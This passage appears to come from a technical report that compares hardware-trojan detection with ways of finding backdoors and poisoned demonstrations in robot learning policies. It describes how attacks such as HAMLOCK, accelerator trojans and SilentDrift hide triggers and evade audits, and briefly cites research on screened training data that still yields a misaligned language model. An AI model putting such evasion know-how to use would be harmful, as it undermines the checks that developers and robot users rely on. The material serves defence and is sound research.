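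Engineers look for hardware trojans by running the chip on test inputs, measuring side effects such as its power use, analyzing the design before manufacture, or photographing the finished chip. Nearly all of these methods depend on a trusted description of the chip or a trusted sample, and a robot policy has neither.

### Why ordinary tests miss a trojan

A factory tests its chips for manufacturing defects by applying inputs that exercise the gates in the design and comparing the outputs with the correct ones. The engineers who write these tests don't know about a trojan that somebody added later, so they don't design any inputs to test for it.

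Suppose a trojan acts only when eight internal signals take their rare values at the same moment. Each signal does so in 5% of random tests, independently of the others. The chance that one random test sets off the trojan is

$$P = 0.05^8 \approx 3.9 \times 10^{-11}$$

or about once in 26 billion tests. A batch of 100,000 random tests has about one chance in 256,000 of doing it, and a tester who wants a 95% chance needs about 77 billion. The attacker knows the condition and can create it on purpose.

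To reveal a trojan, a test must set it off and carry its effect to an output that the tester can see. In *MERO* (2009), Chakraborty, Wolff and colleagues measured how often tests did each on eight standard test circuits, using trigger signals that take their rare value at most 20% of the time. Standard defect tests set off 75% of trojans with two trigger signals and revealed 58%. With four trigger signals, they set off only 20% and revealed 13%. On one circuit, 100,000 random tests set off 93% of the four-signal trojans but revealed just 30%.

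Testing for every possible trojan isn't practical either. Chakraborty and colleagues estimate that a circuit of only 451 gates has about 100 billion possible trojans, even if each has at most four trigger signals and changes a single point in the circuit.

### Aiming tests at rare states

A tester can improve these odds without knowing the trojan. An attacker who wants to stay hidden will choose rare conditions, so the tester can try to produce as many rare conditions as possible. The method in *MERO* starts from a trusted copy of the design and simulates it on random inputs to find the signals that rarely take one of their values. It then flips the bits of each input one at a time, keeping a flip if it puts more of those signals at their rare values. It stops when every rare signal has reached its rare value a set number of times, usually 1,000.

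Small gains on each signal multiply. If the chosen tests put each of the eight signals at its rare value 20% of the time instead of 5%, and the signals remain independent, the trojan activates about once in 390,000 tests, 65,536 times as often as before. In simulations, Chakraborty and colleagues matched or beat the detection rate of random tests with about 85% fewer tests.

The same multiplication also limits the method. If each of $q$ independent trigger signals reaches its rare value at least $N$ times, the expected number of times the whole condition occurs is

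$$S = c\,N \prod_{i=2}^{q} p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that signal $i$ takes its rare value and $c$ is a constant, at least 1, that depends on the test set. With $N=1{,}000$, $c=1$ and probabilities of 5%, a two-signal trigger occurs about 50 times, but a four-signal trigger occurs 0.125 times, so the tester will probably miss it. A trojan can also wait for a series of events, which means that the tester has to produce the rare condition repeatedly.

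A customer who buys a finished processor usually lacks the design needed to work out which signals are rare. *COVERT* (2026) finds rare internal events in an open processor design and has a language model write programs that should cause similar events in other processors. On two other open designs, which stood in for commercial products, the programs covered more than 80% of triggers built from the rarest 5% of events. The method needs no golden chip, but it assumes that events that are rare in one processor are also rare in others.

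### Searching scenes and instructions

A robot tester could likewise fill a simulator with unusual objects, words and starting positions. In some ways this search is easier than the one on a chip. Most published robot backdoors respond to one cue, so a tester can look for them by trying cues one at a time instead of in every combination. When a backdoor combines two cues, either may be enough to trigger it, as the object and the phrase in BackdoorVLA often were. A digital trojan with eight conditions, by contrast, would do nothing if only seven were met.

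A tester with 1,000 possible trigger objects and a policy that fails a third of its ordinary runs can narrow the list by repeated testing. The tester runs the policy once with each object, drops the objects with which the robot succeeds, and repeats the test with the rest. If ordinary failures are independent, six rounds take about 1,500 runs, fewer than the 2,000 in LIBERO's official protocol, and leave one or two harmless objects on the list. A trigger that disrupts 95% of runs would remain on the list after all six rounds about three times in four.

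The estimate assumes that the list includes the trigger in a form the policy responds to. The trigger's size mattered in GoBA, and its position mattered in DropVLA. Testing each object at five sizes and in ten positions would increase the search from 1,500 runs to 75,000. A policy trained on real camera images may also not respond to a simulated copy of its trigger.

Rare-state testing is also easier to measure on a chip. The design lists every signal, and each signal has only two values, so a tester can count how many of these values the tests have reached. Nobody has a complete list of the objects and phrases a robot might encounter, and a policy's internal activity consists of continuous numbers with no designated rare value. Robot developers can still search deliberately for unusual conditions, but they can't calculate how much of the search remains.

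### Side-channel fingerprints

A trojan that never goes off during testing still contains circuitry, which uses power and slightly delays nearby signals. Agrawal, Baktir and colleagues (2007) proposed detecting these side effects by comparing each chip with a few trusted ones. In their method, testers measure the power use, temperature or electromagnetic emissions of a few chips from a batch and build a statistical fingerprint. They then take those chips apart to check that they are genuine. If so, the fingerprint can serve as a reference for the rest of the batch, which stays intact.

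In its simplest form, the comparison is

$$z = \frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}$$

where $x$ is the measurement for the suspect chip, $\mu$ is the average for the trusted chips, and $\sigma$ is the spread that manufacturing and measurement normally cause. A trojan that adds $\delta$ to the measurement moves $z$ by $\delta/\sigma$. If clean chips vary by 2% in power use and the trojan adds 0.01%, $z$ moves by only 0.005. Repeated measurements average out the instrument's noise but not the differences between chips.

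Agrawal and colleagues used power simulations and signal processing to detect trojans 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller than the circuit around them. They warned that finding smaller ones in chips with tens or hundreds of millions of transistors would require changes to how companies design chips. Later researchers combined this approach with rare-state testing. *MERS* generates tests that make rarely used parts of the circuit switch more often, so a hidden trojan consumes more power relative to the rest of the circuit, even if it isn't triggered.

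Chip designers can also build sensors into the chip. *Mitigating Hardware Trojan Risks in the Global IC Supply Chain*, a thesis from the University of Waterloo, used networks of ring oscillators, small circuits whose frequency responds to changes around them. The sensors correctly classified every clean and infected device on a 28-nanometer process, but the test used only one benchmark trojan. Becker and colleagues point out that an attacker could tamper with such detection circuits too.

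*A2* (Yang, Hicks and colleagues, 2016) presents a trojan small enough to defeat both ordinary testing and power measurement. Its trigger is an analog circuit that stores a little charge each time a seldom-used wire changes value. If the changes come quickly enough, the stored charge activates the payload, which gives an ordinary program full control of the processor. Otherwise the charge leaks away and the circuit resets. A digital version needs 91 cells, the standard building blocks of a chip, while the analog version needs as little as one gate. The analog trojan occupied less than 0.08% of the area of the processor the team manufactured.

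The attack worked on all ten chips tested. Five ordinary programs, each run at six temperatures from −25°C to 100°C, never set off the trojan. The processor drew between 16.6 and 23.7 milliwatts running them, and its readings varied by up to 3 microwatts. In simulations, the trigger itself drew at most 0.5 microwatts, even when an attack program drove it as hard as possible. Five programs are a small sample of what a processor might run, but a tester would have to produce dozens of rare events in quick succession to set off the trojan by chance.

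The closest thing to a side channel in a robot policy is the network's internal activity. A defender with the model file can read every value almost exactly, without the measurement noise and variation between chips that can mask a small hardware trojan. However, activity varies greatly from scene to scene, so the defender still needs to know what is normal.

Even before it activates, a hardware trojan also has a physical presence that a policy backdoor may lack. A2's trigger constantly monitors a wire and always consumes some power. BadVLA drastically changed the policy's internal representation, but mainly when the trigger was in view. Measuring the policy's internal activity in clean scenes might therefore reveal little about such a backdoor, but a monitor on the running robot might catch it when it activates.

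### The golden-reference problem

Fingerprinting works for chips because engineers can certify a few by taking them apart and because clean chips of the same design closely resemble each other, but neither condition holds for trained policies.

No inspection can currently certify that billions of weights contain no backdoor. A defender could train a reference policy on trusted demonstrations instead, but two clean training runs normally produce different weights. Any new parts of the network start from random values, and the examples arrive in a random order. Two networks can even have different weights and do exactly the same thing. For two successive layers with weights $W_1$ and $W_2$,

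$$W_2\, f(W_1 x) = (W_2 P^{\top})\, f(P W_1 x)$$

where $f$ acts on each unit separately and $P$ puts the units of the middle layer in another order. A thousand units have $1{,}000!$ possible orders, all of which give the same output. A weight-by-weight comparison between two independently trained networks would flag almost everything.

The comparison makes more sense between two policies fine-tuned from the same base model, because their weights start out identical and many of them barely change. A developer could use it to find which parts a contractor altered during fine-tuning. If the base model already had a backdoor, both policies could inherit it, and the comparison would not reveal it.

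Comparing behavior avoids the problem of reordered weights, but clean policies can react very differently to unfamiliar scenes, as they did when researchers altered the scenes in LIBERO. If two policies respond differently to an odd object, the cause might be poor generalization in one of them rather than a backdoor.

A developer could also repeat the training with the same data, random seed, software and hardware. In principle, that could reveal whether a contractor had tampered with the original run. It wouldn't reveal poisoned demonstrations, because the second run would learn from them too.

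Unlike chip testers, robot developers can test one copy of a model file as often as necessary and apply the result to every robot that runs the same file. A cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the file, can confirm that the copies are identical, though it doesn't indicate whether the original was clean. Chips in a batch can differ because an attacker may tamper with only a few of them, so a sample can miss the trojan. If 1% of the chips contain a trojan, five random chips will all be clean 95% of the time.

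### Analyzing the design before manufacture

If a supplier or a rogue employee added the trojan while the chip was still a design, an analyst can look for it in the design, usually by examining a netlist, which records every gate and the connections between them. The analyst doesn't have to trigger the trojan, because its gates are in the netlist.

A rare trigger tends to leave a recognizable structure. *Explainability Methods for Hardware Trojan Detection* (2026) describes the usual pattern, in which many signals feed into a small group of gates, making the combined condition rare, and the result leads to a point where the payload can affect an output. Detection software measures features such as the number of inputs to nearby gates and the distance to the chip's inputs and outputs.

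*ADVERSARIAL* (2026) presents a method that needs neither a clean copy of the design nor examples of known trojans. It learns which connection patterns are common in the design under test and ranks gates by how far their surroundings depart from those patterns. An engineer who has time to inspect only a small percentage of the gates can start with those that depart most. A trojan whose structure exactly matched the normal circuitry could escape detection, but *ADVERSARIAL* describes this as impractical in a dense chip because the trojan must still tap the signals it alters.

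This approach can't detect trojans that don't appear in the netlist. *An Automated Framework for Generating Stealthy Cell-Embedded Hardware Trojans* (2026) hides the trojan inside a standard cell, which the netlist still refers to by its usual name. Netlist analysis also can't reveal changes a factory makes afterwards. Analog trojans like A2 are outside the scope of *ADVERSARIAL*.

A defender with the model file can inspect every weight and connection, much as they could inspect a netlist. But the structural signs of a digital trojan are normal in a neural network, where a single unit often has thousands of inputs. Ordinary data poisoning also doesn't seem to create a distinct trigger unit. When Amgain and colleagues poisoned an image classifier in the standard way, they found no single neuron whose activity cleanly separated triggered images from clean ones, and they had to alter the weights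 deliberately to get one. An attacker who contributes only demonstrations can't alter the weights directly, so the backdoor is likely to be spread across the network and hard to find by looking for an unusual component.

Ranking what to inspect first carries over better. A robot developer can't watch a million episodes before training, but staff could watch the few hundred that differ most from the rest. As with the netlist, poisoned examples will rank low if the attacker makes them look typical.

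### Imaging the finished chip

The most direct check on a factory is to photograph the chip and compare it with the layout, the drawing that specifies the position of every cell. Engineers remove silicon from the back of the chip until the lowest layer is exposed, then scan that layer with an electron microscope. Software aligns the images with the layout and checks whether each cell matches. The process destroys the chip, so it can only be used on samples.

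In *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023), Puschner, Moos and colleagues tested this on four generations of chips, each with smaller features than the last. One team created ten differences between each chip and its layout to stand in for trojans, and another team tried to find them. Some were logic cells where there should have been filler, and others were cells swapped for a different type. Together they affected 40 of 3.4 million cells.

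| Chip generation | Cells | Added cells found | Swapped cells found | False alarms | Imaging time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 136 | 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 6 | 23 hours |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 15 | 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 360 | 36 hours |

The software found 37 of the 40 changes and raised 517 false alarms, about 14 for each change it found. Dust and debris caused many of the false alarms. Each one only requires someone to look at another picture of a cell, but the same rate would be unacceptable in a system that stops a robot at every alarm. All three missed changes were swapped cells on the 28-nanometer chip, which also produced most of the false alarms.

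Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) solved part of the problem with better software. In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, they reanalyzed the same images by comparing the positions of vias, the vertical connections that appear as bright spots. They found all 40 changes and had fewer false alarms on three of the four chips.

They also found that some cells with different functions look the same in the images. Typical pairs have opposite outputs, such as an inverter, which reverses its input, and a buffer, which passes it unchanged. The 28-nanometer cell library contained five pairs that they couldn't distinguish with their measure, and the 90- and 40-nanometer libraries contained one each. In a processor design, swapping two cells at 28 nanometers or three at 65 was enough to make every program run with full privileges. They completed the layouts and simulated them but didn't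 manufacture the chips. The altered processors had no trigger, so testing a forbidden operation would have exposed them.

Becker and colleagues had already described a trojan made by changing the dopants, the impurities that determine how parts of a transistor conduct, so that a gate always gives the same output. The wiring and the visible layout of the transistors stay the same. In a design based on Intel's random number generator, this change could reduce the unpredictability of a 128-bit number to any level the attacker chose. With 32 unpredictable bits left, an attacker would need at most about 4 billion guesses instead of $3 \times 10^{38}$. The weakened generator still passed its built-in self-test and a standard set of randomness tests.

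Becker and colleagues expected ordinary optical inspection to miss the dopant change. The following year, *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits* (Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues, 2014) showed on a purpose-built chip that an electron microscope can distinguish the dopants. The cost is still disputed. Dorschel and colleagues expect that images good enough to show dopants across a whole chip would be extremely expensive, because they require more preparation, microscope time and sacrificed samples.

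Trojans that are hard to detect by imaging can be easier to find by testing, and vice versa. Yang and colleagues note that a dopant trojan has to use existing circuits, so it can't easily have an elaborate trigger. A2 has an elaborate trigger but needs an extra cell, and Puschner's team found all 16 of the cells that had been added in their imaging study. Imaging might therefore catch A2 where testing fails, although the study didn't include analog trojans like A2. A commentary on A2 in Communications of the ACM was less optimistic about technical defenses and suggested that a trusted third party monitor the factory, which is closer to supplier accreditation.

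Imaging has no direct equivalent for a trained policy. A chip's layout specifies which cell belongs in each position, so a single wrong cell is evidence of a fault even if nobody knows what it does. A policy's weights have no such specification, because they are produced by training and the developer learns their values only when training ends. Better tools for interpreting a network wouldn't be enough on their own, because a defender who fully understood a behavior would still have to decide whether anyone had intended it.

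A developer can make two narrower comparisons that resemble imaging, checking a dataset against the original recordings or a downloaded model against the publisher's file. Like imaging, both detect only changes made after the reference was created. Dorschel and colleagues therefore assume that the chip layout itself is clean.

Their remedy for the lookalike cells may be more useful to robot developers than the microscope. A chip designer can use only one cell from each indistinguishable pair, which makes a swap visible and has a negligible effect on area and performance. A robot developer could similarly remove inputs that a task doesn't need and that reviewers can't easily check. For example, a policy that never receives the arm's joint positions can't read a trigger from them directly. It might still see the arm's pose in the camera images, though, and some tasks need the joint readings.

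### Trojans in AI accelerators

A trojan in the processor that runs the policy can make a robot misbehave even when its training data and model file are clean. Clements and Lao published the first such attack on a neural network in 2018. They altered the circuitry of a few neurons and left the weights unchanged. Altering an average of 0.03% of the neurons in one layer was enough to make a handwritten-digit classifier mislabel a chosen image.

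That attacker had to know the network before the chip was made. In *Evil from Within*, Warnecke, Speith and colleagues (2023) removed this requirement with a trojan that an attacker can program after the chip is made. They added it to the design of a commercial AI accelerator, a processor specialized for neural networks. Once the attacker has obtained the model and loaded the backdoor, the accelerator replaces 30 of the model's parameters whenever it runs that model. A traffic-sign classifier then read stop signs as right-of-way signs when a trigger was present. The trojan enlarged the circuit by 0.24% and didn't slow it down.

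The model file never changes, so its hash remains correct and a scan of the weights finds nothing. A golden chip may not exist. If the accelerator's designer or a supplier inserted the trojan, every chip contains it, and so does the layout used for imaging.

Amgain and colleagues split the backdoor between the model and the chip. In their attack, HAMLOCK, at most three neurons in the model respond strongly to the trigger, but the model still classifies the image correctly. A circuit on the chip detects the strong response and changes the answer. The simplest version worked on every triggered image in four standard datasets. According to Help Net Security's *A hardware neural network backdoor that hides in plain sight*, two tools for finding tampered models missed it, and fine-tuning didn't weaken it. Retraining the model on triggered images didn't help, because the model already labeled them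 correctly.

Amgain and colleagues call the hardware part undetectable, but they ran no hardware detection tests. They argue that logic testing would have too many inputs to try and that the added circuitry falls within normal manufacturing variation. Help Net Security gives the added area as around 0.1% at most, but reports that power use on one of the three chips rose by about 1% in the simple version and by a few percent in another version. Fingerprinting might detect a change of that size if the customer had a clean chip for comparison.

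How much of this applies to robots depends on the processor. HAMLOCK targets custom chips for small devices and does not cover general-purpose GPUs or CPUs. All three attacks used image classifiers, not policies that produce movements. Warnecke's 30 parameters were 0.069% of the model, which implies a total of about 43,000, while a current VLA has billions. The experiment doesn't show how many parameters a trojan would have to replace to redirect a robot. Swarup Bhunia, one of HAMLOCK's developers, told Help Net Security that he expects the method to extend to language models on custom accelerators and that his team is working on it.

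Bhunia recommends verifying the manufactured silicon and monitoring the model's internal behavior while it runs. A robot company could add a simpler check, using the model file as a reference for what the accelerator should compute, apart from small rounding differences. The company could save the robot's camera images, instructions and outputs, run the same inputs through the same model on a processor from another manufacturer, and compare the outputs. If the model adds random noise when it produces movements, both runs must use the same noise.

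A large disagreement between the two processors would suggest a problem with the hardware or an error in the software that prepares the model for it. The replay would find nothing until the robot had encountered the trigger, so it wouldn't prevent the first incident. It also can't detect a backdoor that lies entirely in the weights, because both processors would reproduce it.

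## Auditing demonstration datasets before training

A poisoned episode is a file that developers can watch, measure and remove before it affects any weights. Such episodes are hard to find, though, because the largest collections contain more video than anyone can watch, and legitimate recordings have so many faults that a malicious one may not stand out.

### How many episodes to watch

The simplest audit is to watch a random sample. If $K$ of a dataset's $N$ episodes are poisoned and a reviewer watches $n$ of them, the chance of drawing at least one poisoned episode is

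$$P = 1 - \binom{N-K}{n}\Big/\binom{N}{n}$$

The chance that a random sample misses every poisoned episode is the share of all possible samples of that size that contain only clean episodes. Bühler and Schutera disabled a robot arm with three poisoned episodes alongside 320 clean ones. A reviewer who watched a random 32 of those 323 episodes would have had a 27% chance of seeing at least one poisoned episode. If 230 of SmolVLA's 22,900 training episodes were poisoned, watching a random 1% of the set would give a reviewer about a 90% chance of seeing at least one.

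The reviewer also has to recognize the poisoned episode. If that happens with probability $r$ each time, the chance of catching at least one is approximately

$$P \approx 1 - \left(1 - r\,\frac{n}{N}\right)^{K}$$

| Poisoned episodes | All episodes | Episodes watched | Reviewer recognizes all | Recognizes half | Recognizes one in ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 323 | 32 | 27% | 14% | 3% |
| 230 | 22,900 | 229 | 90% | 68% | 21% |
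| 3 | 22,900 | 229 | 3% | 1.5% | 0.3% |

The last row applies if an attack needs a fixed number of poisoned episodes instead of a fixed share of the dataset. To have a 95% chance of drawing at least one of three poisoned episodes, a reviewer must watch about 63% of the dataset, whatever its size.

Watching every demonstration may still be practical for smaller datasets. SmolVLA's dataset has 10.6 million frames, or about 98 hours of video at 30 frames a second, which one person could watch in under three working weeks. The AI Robot Association's 80,809 hours would take one person about 40 years.

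A reviewer can do better by sampling from every contributor. If the 230 poisoned episodes filled five of SmolVLA's 481 datasets, a sample of one episode from each dataset would include five of them. An attacker who hides a few poisoned episodes among many good ones is harder to catch. If a dataset of average size contained one poisoned episode, the three-episode sample used to screen MolmoAct2's community data would include it only about 10% of the time.

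The least certain number in the formula is $r$. *RoboMIND 2.0* (2025) describes quality-control staff who review videos against twelve criteria, including unintended contact, irregular motion and failed tasks. The criteria cover common faults in remotely operating a robot. A reviewer applying them would probably notice a robot that never moves, but might approve a smooth, competent movement that doesn't match its instruction. Bühler and Schutera consider it an open question how few poisoned episodes an auditor could still detect.

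### Comparing the instruction with the recording

One useful check, which software can run on every episode, is whether the robot followed its instruction. This matters most for attacks like GoBA, which substitute a whole task. *TMT* (2026) shows an example on a real robot, which is told to put a carrot in a pot but instead picks up a knife and moves it to the middle of the workspace. The same movement could be a legitimate demonstration of another task, so an auditor has to compare it with the instruction to detect the problem.

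*Auditing Instruction-Trajectory Mismatches in Multimodal Robot Demonstrations* (Holk, Takanami and colleagues, 2026) describes a check for honest labeling mistakes of this kind. Software turns each recording into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar recordings. It then checks the task labels of the 30 most similar recordings and compares the embedding with the average for each task. If a recording labeled "place the bottle in the box" resembles recordings labeled "pick up the bottle," its label is probably wrong.

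The software makes this comparison separately for each camera and for the robot's own readings, since any one of them may be uninformative. It combines the results as

$$\log p(y) = \sum_m r_m \log p_m(y) + \text{const}, \qquad r_m = 1 - \frac{H(p_m)}{\log C}$$

Here $p_m(y)$ is the probability that source $m$ gives to task $y$, $C$ is the number of tasks, and $H$ is the entropy, or spread, of the probabilities. A camera's weight $r_m$ is near 1 when its probabilities are concentrated on one task and near 0 when they are spread evenly across the tasks.

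Holk and colleagues deliberately mislabeled 30% of the episodes in their tests. In a set of 2,980 real-robot demonstrations, the software flagged 99.2% of the wrong labels, and 99.9% of the episodes it flagged had a wrong label or a poor camera view. On a second real-robot dataset, correcting the flagged labels raised the trained policy's success rate from 73.8% to 90.0% across 80 runs. Removing the flagged episodes raised it only to 78.8%, because some of them were useful. Correcting a label is riskier if an attacker changed it, because the attacker may also have changed something else in the recording.

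These tests didn't include poisoned data. If an attacker's substituted task also appears elsewhere in the dataset with the correct label, the software would probably catch it. If the task is new, no existing label fits, and the software may only report low confidence. The method also needs a fixed list of tasks with several episodes each, so it suits a planned collection better than a dataset like MolmoAct2's, which has 146,485 distinct instructions.

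A vision-language model could check instructions without such a list. *I-FailSense* (2025) trains one on sensible behavior paired with a similar but wrong instruction, such as a robot lifting the red block when told to lift the blue one. But machine-written descriptions of robot video contain many errors. For *ProcVLM* (2026), reviewers checked automatic descriptions of the steps in 92,465 recordings. They accepted a recording only if every description was right and every step boundary was accurate to within a second, and 49% passed. An auditor who compared recordings with such descriptions would find many mismatches unrelated to an attack.

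False alarms matter more when poisoned episodes are rare. A check that catches every poisoned episode and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones would raise about 230 false alarms in SmolVLA's dataset. If the dataset contained 230 poisoned episodes, about half the alarms would be real, but if it contained three, almost none would be. But as in chip imaging, each false alarm requires only a second look.

Trigger words need a different check because the rest of the instruction may be normal. *CogACT2* (2026) corrects or removes incomplete, corrupted and ambiguous instructions, which could eliminate a nonsense trigger word. Counting words would also expose a word that appears in three of 323 instructions for a single task, but it may work less well on a large community collection, where thousands of ordinary words may be just as rare.

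### Testing the motion

Developers already run many checks on recorded movements, mainly to find broken sensors and careless operation. *Physical Words* (2026) checks for sudden jumps, frozen motion and unusually short or long episodes. It groups recordings by robot type and control frequency, then sets limits by starting from the 1st and 99th percentiles of each measurement and adjusting them by hand. These limits catch even physically possible movements if they are unusual for that type of robot.

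Other checks compare two records of the same movement. In *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026), software uses the joint angles to calculate the gripper's position and orientation, then compares them with the recorded values, allowing a difference of 1 cm and 2 degrees. It also checks whether the joints move in the commanded direction. The *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (2026) describes using the recorded joint angles to draw a simulated robot over the camera image, then measuring how well it overlaps the real one. An attacker who paired a video with data from a different movement would have trouble passing that test.

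Data that nobody has tampered with can also fail these tests. The full set of checks flagged 135 of the 10,207 hours covered by *Data Pyramid*, or 1.3%. *EWAM* (2026) reports that most of the datasets its developers inspected had some misalignment between the robot's state and its actions, along with sudden jumps and abnormal values. A flagged episode is therefore much more likely to contain a fault than an attack, unless an auditor finds something else suspicious about it.

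An auditor can also replay an episode by sending the recorded actions to the robot or a simulator and checking whether they produce the same movement. Replay works best for simulated data, where the auditor can restore the exact starting scene. With a real recording, the objects' weights and exact positions may be unknown, and a small difference in either can change whether a grasp succeeds.

These motion checks are all likely to miss a competent demonstration of the wrong task. Human operators recorded GoBA's poisoned episodes by steering the robot normally, so the joint data, commands and video should be consistent with one another.

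### Frozen and copied frames

The poison in Bühler and Schutera's experiment should be much easier to find because each poisoned episode repeated one camera frame throughout and paired it with a constant action. An ordinary demonstration may include a pause, but the robot has to move to complete its task.

An auditor might be able to identify episodes in which the recorded command never changed without opening the video. According to *RADAR*, LeRobot datasets can store the minimum, maximum and average of selected signals for each episode. If every action's minimum equals its maximum, the command stayed constant throughout the episode. An attacker could falsify these summaries, so the auditor should recalculate them from the data.

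Some cleaning software might remove this poison without anyone realizing it was malicious. *OpenWAM* (2026), for example, uses software that trims motionless footage from the start and end of each episode and removes episodes in which the arm moves but the camera image is frozen. Removing the poison would protect the trained policy, but unless the developer keeps the deleted files and records the reason for each deletion, nobody will think to check what else the contributor uploaded.

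Searching for copies across episodes could reveal more. Bühler and Schutera made their poisoned episodes from clean recordings, so the frozen image in each should match the opening frame of the original if both are in the dataset. Automatically removing duplicates is riskier. *Physical Words* treats recordings of the same task and scene as near-duplicates if the wrist positions differ by less than 2 cm. That rule is reasonable for reducing repetition, but a program that kept one of each pair could discard the original and keep a poisoned copy.

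### Outliers in learned representations

Some changes are hard to describe in advance, so researchers have looked for signs of poisoning in the internal activations of a model trained on the suspect data. Two methods from 2018, spectral signatures and activation clustering, became standard starting points for classifiers.

*Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) credits spectral signatures to Tran and colleagues, who developed them for images. As *SCRUB-FL* (2026) explains, a model that learns to rely on a trigger tends to represent all the triggered examples similarly. An auditor takes every example with one label, records the model's activity on each, and finds the direction in which the activity varies most. Each example then gets the score

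$$s_i = \left((a_i - \bar a)\cdot v\right)^2$$

where $a_i$ is the activity for example $i$, $\bar a$ is the average for that label, and $v$ is the direction of greatest variation. High scores suggest poison.

Activation clustering splits the examples with each label into two groups. An unusually small group may be the poisoned one, but the usual grouping method always produces two groups, even when every example is clean. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026), which applies both methods to medical images, therefore flags the smaller group only if it contains at most 35% of the examples, though clean data can still cause false alarms.

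Robot data doesn't fit either method neatly, because an episode has no class label and its actions are continuous. An auditor could group episodes by instruction, but operators, camera positions and stages of the task also change the model's activity. If the trigger shifts the activity by a distance $\Delta$ in a share $\rho$ of the examples, it adds a variance of $\rho(1-\rho)\Delta^2$ in that direction. To stand out clearly, this has to exceed the largest natural variance $\lambda$, so

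$$\Delta > \sqrt{\frac{\lambda}{\rho(1-\rho)}}$$

The shift must be more than 3.3 times the natural standard deviation at a 10% poisoning rate, and about 10 times at 1%. A trigger that strongly changes the model's activity might produce a shift that large, but at low poisoning rates the direction of greatest variation is more likely to reflect who operated the robot or where the camera was placed.

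### Tracing behavior back to episodes

Attribution methods start with something a policy does and estimate which training examples caused it. The direct way is to retrain the policy without each episode in turn, which is far too expensive for a large dataset. Influence functions, which *TUCO* (2026) uses to select simulated demonstrations, estimate the answer from a single trained policy:

$$\Psi(z) = -\nabla_\theta f^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta \ell(z)$$

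Here $f$ measures the behavior of interest, $\ell(z)$ is the loss on training example $z$, and $H$ describes how the training loss curves around the learned weights $\theta$. The result estimates how much $f$ would change if $z$ counted slightly more in training.

In *CUPID*, Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to whole demonstrations. They trained a policy, ran it 25 to 100 times, and scored each run 1 for success or −1 for failure. For every action in those runs, they estimated how strongly each recorded step encouraged it. A demonstration scores well if it encouraged actions in successful runs and badly if it encouraged actions in failed ones.

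In one test, a robot had to tuck a bin under another object. Two-thirds of the demonstrations slid the bin, and the rest picked it up first. The researchers then changed the bin's weight distribution so that sliding no longer worked, and the original policy failed every run. *CUPID* used only failed runs to select demonstrations for training a new policy, which succeeded in 84% to 88% of runs.

The *CUPID* experiments covered demonstrations of mixed quality, unreliable strategies and accidental correlations, but not planted backdoors. Later curation methods, including *ATHENA* (2026) and *Quality over Quantity* (2026), also use influence functions to choose robot demonstrations. Their success at improving ordinary performance wouldn't show that they can find a backdoor. If the trigger is absent from the test runs, the payload never appears, so there are no backdoor failures to trace to a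 poisoned episode. *CUPID* would measure only the episode's side effects on normal tasks, which a successful attacker keeps small.

Attribution may be more useful after an incident. An investigator with recordings of a robot misbehaving could use it to look for the demonstrations that encouraged those actions, without knowing the trigger. However, Agia and colleagues found that scoring a full dataset takes about as much computing as training the policy.

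The closest test to planted poison comes from research on removing demonstrations after training. In *Rethinking Demonstration Unlearning in Imitation Learning for Robotics*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot on 240 demonstrations, 60 of which they had deliberately made worse. They ranked the demonstrations using the model's loss, and the top 60 were exactly the ones they had degraded. When they looked instead for demonstrations by less skilled operators, only 43% of the top 60 came from those operators.

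The perfect result probably overstates how well the method would detect a backdoor. A quarter of the demonstrations were bad, and no trigger distinguished them from the good ones. With a trigger, the policy can fit both kinds, and its loss on poisoned episodes can become as low as on clean ones. A developer could make the test harder to evade by training a trial policy on everyone else's data and then measuring its loss on one contributor's episodes, since that policy would not have learned the contributor's trigger. Its loss would also be high on honest demonstrations from an unfamiliar kitchen, so the auditor would still have to review the high-loss episodes.

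### Small deviations that look like good demonstrations

*SilentDrift* (Xu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack designed to get past motion checks and human reviewers. The poisoned actions move the arm slightly off course during part of the task, with no sudden jump. Small errors add up within an action chunk, so 1 mm per step becomes 5 cm over 50 steps, which is enough to miss a grasp.

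The researchers tested the attack on LIBERO with one poisoned episode per task, or about 2% of the data.

| Model | Clean success, unpoisoned | Clean success, poisoned | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLA-Adapter, a small VLA | 96.6% | 95.3% | 93.2% |
| π0 | 93.2% | 92.4% | 92.7% |

The attack success rate here is the share of normal success lost when the trigger is present, so the attack only has to make the robot fail. The rate fell to 56.1% when the policy chose one action at a time. Gradual deviations worked about as well as abrupt ones.

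The evidence that auditors would miss the attack is weaker. Xu and colleagues describe the poisoned movements as visually indistinguishable from successful demonstrations, but they report no detection rates for reviewers or software. They show sample frames, a plot of the arm's path, similar training-loss curves, and a table in which the attack passes human replay and motion sensors. The loss curves are weak evidence because a few altered steps in 2% of the episodes barely affect the average loss. In the table, GoBA fails both checks, although the motion in its hand-recorded demonstrations should look normal.

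A smooth deviation would pass a simple limit on speed or acceleration, and a reviewer who watches only the video may see a successful task. Screening data for language models has a similar weakness. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso et al., October 2026) showed that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned.

*SilentDrift* may leave a trace that its tests didn't look for. The attack changes the recorded actions and adds a trigger to the images, but the images otherwise still show the original, successful movement. An auditor could add up the difference between the movement that was commanded and the movement that took place:

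$$D = \left\lVert \sum_{t=1}^{k} \left(u_t - (x_{t+1} - x_t)\right) \right\rVert$$

In this formula, $u_t$ is the commanded change in the gripper's position at step $t$, and $x_t$ is the position recorded by the robot or estimated from the video. Random errors partly cancel when added, but a steady drift accumulates. If the robot normally misses its commanded position by about 2 mm per step along the direction of drift, and the misses are independent, the total error over 50 steps would typically be about 14 mm, so a planted drift of 50 mm would stand out.

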